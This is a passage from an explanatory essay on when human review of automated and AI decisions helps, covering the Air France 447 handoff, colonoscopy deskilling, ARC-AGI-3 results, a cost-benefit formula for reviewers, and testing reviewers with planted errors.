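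The test favored people in one respect, because the researchers chose the age and length limits that reduced the models' accuracy most. People still had no clear advantage. But the participants weren't judges, younger defendants may be harder for anyone to predict, and the models were far simpler than current ones. A 22-year-old defendant is also only slightly unusual for a model trained on older people, and not unusual for a person, so the results provide little evidence about very unfamiliar situations.

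### Air France 447

People lose much of their advantage if the situation is new to them too. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic. The fall took less than four and a half minutes and killed all 228 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the findings of the BEA, France's air accident investigator. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control.

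The autopilot stopped when its information became unreliable, which is what designers usually want from a handoff. But the pilots then had to take over an aircraft in a state they didn't understand.

The BEA attributed the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", as FlightGlobal quotes it. Lack of training in the delicate handling an airliner needs at high altitude made the problem worse. The pilots also failed to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the BEA concluded that the pilots probably never understood what had happened.

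The BEA wrote that probe blockage "was known but misunderstood" at the time. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely, so the crash shows that such a handoff can fail, but not how often. The knowledge of other pilots or engineers could help these two pilots only if they had learned it. To predict whether a handoff will work, a designer therefore has to ask what the particular person on duty has seen or practised.

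When a case is new only to the machine, the person can rely on experience. The call screeners had handled many families like the ones given faulty scores. Experience gives the person a good chance of being right but doesn't guarantee it. The Waymo helper in Austin presumably knew what a school bus looks like and still gave the wrong answer.

When a case is new to both the automated system and the person overseeing it, the person has only general knowledge and whatever time there is to work things out. Sometimes that is enough, as it was for the driver who met his first highway traffic break, because most adults know a lot about what a police officer is likely to want. But people don't learn from everyday life how an airliner behaves in thin air, so their instinctive reaction there can be wrong.

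Training can make some of these cases familiar to people, even though they are still new to the machine. An airline can have pilots practise with false airspeed readings in a simulator, including the moment of surprise. But it can only do this for failures somebody has thought of.

### Loss of skill

People can also lose what they have learned when a system does the work for them, as Bainbridge predicted. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

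*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for spotting growths. The software was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

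The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of other changes at the same time. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

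Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, as one would expect if that rate had been partly due to chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it is unclear whether they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

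Other researchers disagree about what to conclude. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout would give much better evidence than either interpretation.

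Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and he too suspected over-reliance.

The right remedy depends on the cause. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, recommends that people who work with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots practise without the autopilot. That should help someone who is forgetting how to do the job. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If it fell because they had come to expect the software's marks on the screen, feedback on the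 growths they missed might have helped them more than extra practice.

A drop like this can also make the software look better than it is. After doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% of those without it. Someone who saw only those two figures would conclude that AI helped, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

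### Puzzles that are new to everyone

Systems are meanwhile getting better at some unfamiliar tasks, sometimes very quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games that the player has never seen. An AI agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

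People can solve these games, but AI models at first failed at them almost completely. The best score on ARC Prize's standard set-up was 0.50% in March. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

Astra's more widely quoted score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness (the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves). The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

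The harness can matter more than how hard the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise since March should therefore be measured only on the standard harness. Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people is less clear, because human players also remember their earlier thinking.

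The results on this test no longer support the old assumption that only people can solve new puzzles, whichever harness is used. An organisation that kept people in charge of unfamiliar cases because of a comparison made in March would have had to repeat the comparison by September.

But a high puzzle score doesn't show that a system can handle unfamiliar cases in a hospital or on a road. A player can learn the rules of a game by trying things, and a bad move does little harm. A doctor can't give a patient one drug after another to find out how an illness works. The game also gives the player reliable information, whereas the pilots of flight 447 had false airspeed readings, and a patient's chart may leave out the most important fact.

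Players of ARC-AGI-3 also know from the start that each game is new. In a real handoff, recognising that a case is new is often the hardest part, and both the blood-test formula and the Cruise car's software failed to do it. A system could be excellent at working out new games and still treat an unfamiliar patient as an ordinary one. Astra's score also doesn't apply to the software in a particular car or scanner, which may be a much simpler model that can't explore at all.

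People's success at the games has the same limits. A person who can solve a puzzle at her own pace may still fail when she has ten seconds to take over from a self-driving car.

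## Working out which decisions need a person

Neither people nor AI systems are reliably better at handling new situations, so no general rule can settle who should decide. But an organisation can estimate whether human review prevents more harm than it causes for a particular kind of decision.

### The sum for one case

Suppose a reviewer checks a system's decision before it takes effect. Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors she corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct outputs she spoils. $H$ is the harm an error does, and $r$ is the cost of the review, including the delay. The average net benefit of reviewing a case is

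$$e\,d\,H - (1-e)\,w\,H - r.$$

The first term is the harm she prevents and the second is the harm she adds. Say an error costs £1,000 and a review costs £5, and she corrects 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs:

| System's error rate | Harm prevented | Harm added | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £6.00 | £9.90 | £5.00 | −£8.90 |
| 5% | £30.00 | £9.50 | £5.00 | £15.50 |
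| 20% | £120.00 | £8.00 | £5.00 | £107.00 |

As with the earlier count of errors, the same reviewer does more harm than good once the system rarely errs.

A reviewer can still be useful if something directs her to the risky cases. Suppose the system makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and a flag picks out 40 cases that contain eight of the errors. Reviewing all 1,000 cases loses £8,900, while reviewing only the flagged 40 gains £4,280.

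With these figures, review pays when the error rate is above

$$\frac{w + r/H}{d + w} = \frac{0.01 + 0.005}{0.61} \approx 2.5\%.$$

If an error cost £1 million instead, the limit would fall only to about 1.6%, because higher stakes also make the reviewer's mistakes more expensive. Having her review only refusals makes more difference. If a wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm but a wrong approval only £100, review at a 1% error rate breaks even instead of losing £8.90.

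*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also derives the simpler rule behind the earlier 7% threshold. It notes that a practical version may have to allow for differences in reviewers' skill, errors that people and systems share, queues, and mistakes that reviewers introduce. The formula above directly covers only the mistakes that reviewers introduce.

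Reviewers' mistakes can determine whether deferring cases improves accuracy. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a system working alone was right in 92.7% of cases. When it deferred its risky cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%, but few organisations know their reviewers' accuracy well enough to tell which result to expect.

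### Where the numbers are weakest

As with confidence thresholds, the error rate is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar cases. If the reported error rate is 1% but the true rate is 20%, the formula gives a loss of £8.90 for a review that is actually worth £107.

The reviewer's figures also come mostly from familiar cases. Suppose that on unfamiliar ones she corrects only 20% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs. Even if the system is wrong one time in five, her review then prevents £40 of harm but causes another £40, and it costs £5. A high error rate is a reason to distrust the system, but it doesn't mean the person will do better.

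AI flagging also misses some errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the checking of payments in America's food benefit programme and counted how many jurisdictions would reach a target error rate. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some types of error.

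The formula also leaves out what an organisation learns from reviews, so the random checks described earlier can be worthwhile even at a loss.

A review also doesn't have to cover everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed drafts written by AI. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check, at 27 minutes, saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. But the model still caught about a third of the planted errors with a single lookup, so one lookup would save time at error rates above about 1.5%. A human reviewer might be better or worse than the model at choosing which line to check.

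### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can't correct 60% of a system's errors unless her job allows it.

A reviewer needs time to reach a judgment before the decision takes effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. If there is too little time, it recommends letting the system act within limits people have set beforehand, rather than adding the action to an approval queue.

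She also needs information the system lacks, or at least a different way of judging the same information. She must also have real authority to refuse. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has held since at least 2019 that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In *Human review*, the ICO also expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. A log with no overrides is a warning sign only if it covers enough cases. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer in the example would override about 16 outputs in 1,000, rightly or wrongly. She would have no overrides in 100 cases about one time in five, but almost never in 1,000.

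Practice keeps a reviewer able to do the task without the system, and an organisation can check that she still can by occasionally having her do it unaided. She must also understand the system. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the ICO's draft guidance, under which a reviewer must be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks".

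Finally, she needs a manageable caseload. If she has so many cases that she corrects only 20% of errors instead of 60%, the £15.50 gain at a 5% error rate becomes a £4.50 loss, even if she spoils no more correct outputs than before.

### Four decisions compared

These conditions vary a great deal between decisions:

| Decision | Time for review | What a person can add | Where people are most useful |
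|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Under a second or two | Almost nothing in time | Setting limits beforehand, studying recordings afterwards |
| Parcel refund | Minutes or days | The customer's account | Appeals and suspicious patterns |
| Benefit refusal | Days or weeks | Missing facts about the claimant | Before each refusal |
| Cancer diagnosis | Usually days | Symptoms, history, further tests | Uncertain scans, diagnosis and treatment |

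Emergency braking fails the first condition. At 50 km/h, a driver who needed the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would travel about 38 metres before touching the controls. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres. Waiting for the driver can cause a crash, so the car has to brake by itself. Engineers still have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before the car brakes, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a bad decision of this kind.

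A parcel refund leaves plenty of time for review, but little is at stake. If a mistake costs £20 and a review costs £5, the reviewer in the example saves more than she costs only when the software is wrong in more than about 43% of cases. The shop should let the software decide, and have people handle disputed refusals and patterns such as 50 claims from one address.

A benefit refusal meets most of the conditions if the agency gives its staff enough time. An official can ask the claimant or her employer for missing facts, as Australian staff did before Robodebt. The harm can also be large, because a claimant who wrongly loses her income may miss the rent. But that harm doesn't appear in the agency's accounts, where a wrong refusal looks like a saving. An agency that counts only its own money will conclude that staff should review approvals and that refusals should be automated. If it also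 counts the claimant's losses, it will usually reach the opposite conclusion.

Diagnosing and treating cancer involves several decisions. Studies of doctors reading scans with AI advice have had results too mixed to assume that adding a person helps, so a hospital should choose an arrangement that has worked in a trial. If a scan looks suspicious, doctors normally do a biopsy before any major treatment, and the new evidence is worth more than another opinion on the same scan. But nobody orders a biopsy when the software wrongly clears a scan, so a hospital that lets software clear scans needs another way to find missed cancers. Choosing a treatment requires the patient as well as a doctor, because the choice depends on what the patient values.

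### When review is too slow or too weak

A system can sometimes stop safely instead of waiting for a person. This works for a car that can pull off the road, but less well for one that stops in front of an ambulance, as some Waymos did in San Francisco. An insulin pump can't stop safely for long, because the patient needs the insulin.

Delaying an irreversible step can be cheaper than reviewing it. Suppose an AI agent moves unwanted files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. If the files' owners notice 80% of the mistakes in that time and can restore them at almost no cost, the average harm of an error falls from £1,000 to £200. At a 5% error rate, a review that would have gained £15.50 on average would then lose 90p. Delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake, and delaying urgent surgery would be harmful.

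Staff can also check a sample of past decisions, but this helps the people in the sample only if the organisation can put things right. A targeted sample finds many more problems than a random one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by a measure of how much bias affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random sample of the same size.

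The ranking can only find the kind of harm it measures. It also can't show how common errors are overall, because reviewers deliberately look where errors are likely. An organisation therefore needs to review a random sample of decisions as well. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft guidance doesn't count ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement in a decision. This means sampling can make a system safer without exempting it from the rules on automated decisions.

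Appeals use the knowledge of the person with the most reason to find the mistake. They can't replace sampling, because many people never appeal, as with Robodebt, and those who wrongly receive money have no reason to.

If these safeguards show that the system is failing, the organisation should withdraw it. The ICO suggests returning to manual decisions when errors exceed an agreed limit, and agreeing how long this will last while developers fix the fault. The organisation should set the limit in advance because it can always argue for trying one more update first, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin. It also needs staff who can still do the work manually. A firm that dismissed those staff when it bought the software may be unable to switch it off.

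### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors to measure the share that reviewers correct, as Anthropic did with its approval prompts. Many airports do this routinely with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the item, she learns at once that it was a test and inspects the bag again without it.

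Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 threat image projection tests on 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport aimed to add a threat image to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. It also sent people through security with real prohibited items 1,184 times, and screeners caught 79% of the items.

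Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so testing them with planted images overstates how well they catch real ones. But it does identify the better screeners, since someone whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. The catch rate on planted images also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

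Comparing reviewers fairly takes many test cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the test remained hard enough. If the result affects someone's job, they recommend a more reliable measure, which took an average of 214 images. Smaller tests give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

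The airport's data also don't show how often screeners raised false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate $w$. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors, so an organisation that wants both figures should include outputs it knows to be correct and count how many the reviewer spoils.

Planted errors can improve a reviewer's work as well as measure it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planting some makes them less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for an occasional T or O. When the researchers planted extra Ts and told the students afterwards where each one was, the students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. When the researchers planted Os instead, only the detection of Os improved.

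Tests that use planted errors can show only a limited amount about unfamiliar cases. A hospital that plants missed fractures learns how well its radiologists catch missed fractures, and may make them better at it, but it learns little about how well they would catch an error nobody has thought to plant. Varying the planted errors helps, and so does keeping a few kinds out of training and using them only in tests.

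Similar tests are possible in office work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants were warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 faults (39%) that were subtle enough to pass those checks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Testing reviewers is therefore more reliable than asking them whether they have checked properly.

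At a 5% error rate, the earlier formula gives a gain of £5.20 per case for a reviewer who catches 39% of errors. The advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, which would raise the gain to about £14, while the beginners fixed 17%, which would turn it into a loss of about £6. These rates are rough because they come from only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but they suggest that whether review is worthwhile can depend on who does it.

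Participants fixed 28% of the subtle faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 subtle faults that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If larger studies confirm this, an annual test with planted errors would do little to keep reviewers alert for the rest of the year.

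### Paying for someone to answer

An organisation may still want a person to make a decision when the sum is negative, because someone ought to answer for it. It can use the formula to work out the effects of that choice. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 benefit decisions with a 1% error rate. The reviewer in the example corrects 60 of the 100 errors but changes 99 correct decisions to wrong ones. The agency pays £50,000 for her time, and 39 more people get a wrong decision than if the software had decided alone.

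The £50,000 may be a reasonable price for giving every claimant a decision that an official can defend, but the 39 wrong decisions are harder to justify to the people who receive them. The agency could reduce that number by requiring a written reason for each override and a colleague's agreement. If that cut the share of correct decisions the official wrongly overrides from 1% to 0.2% without reducing her corrections, she would correct 60 errors and add about 20. At the same price per review, the net loss would fall from £8.90 to about £1 per case, plus the cost of the colleague's time.

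The person who reviews the result must be able to find out which facts the system used, explain the decision in terms of the claimant's own case, listen to her reply and change the outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment that falls short of this. A hiring manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave him a low score. In the ICO's view, the rejection lacks meaningful human involvement, so the employer must provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to contest the result.

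It also has to be clear who is responsible for oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system, they found two people formally responsible for overseeing it, and a risk that each would leave the job to the other. A rejected candidate needs the name of one person who can reopen the case. If the fault affected other candidates, that person must also be able to get their cases reopened, including those of candidates who never complained.
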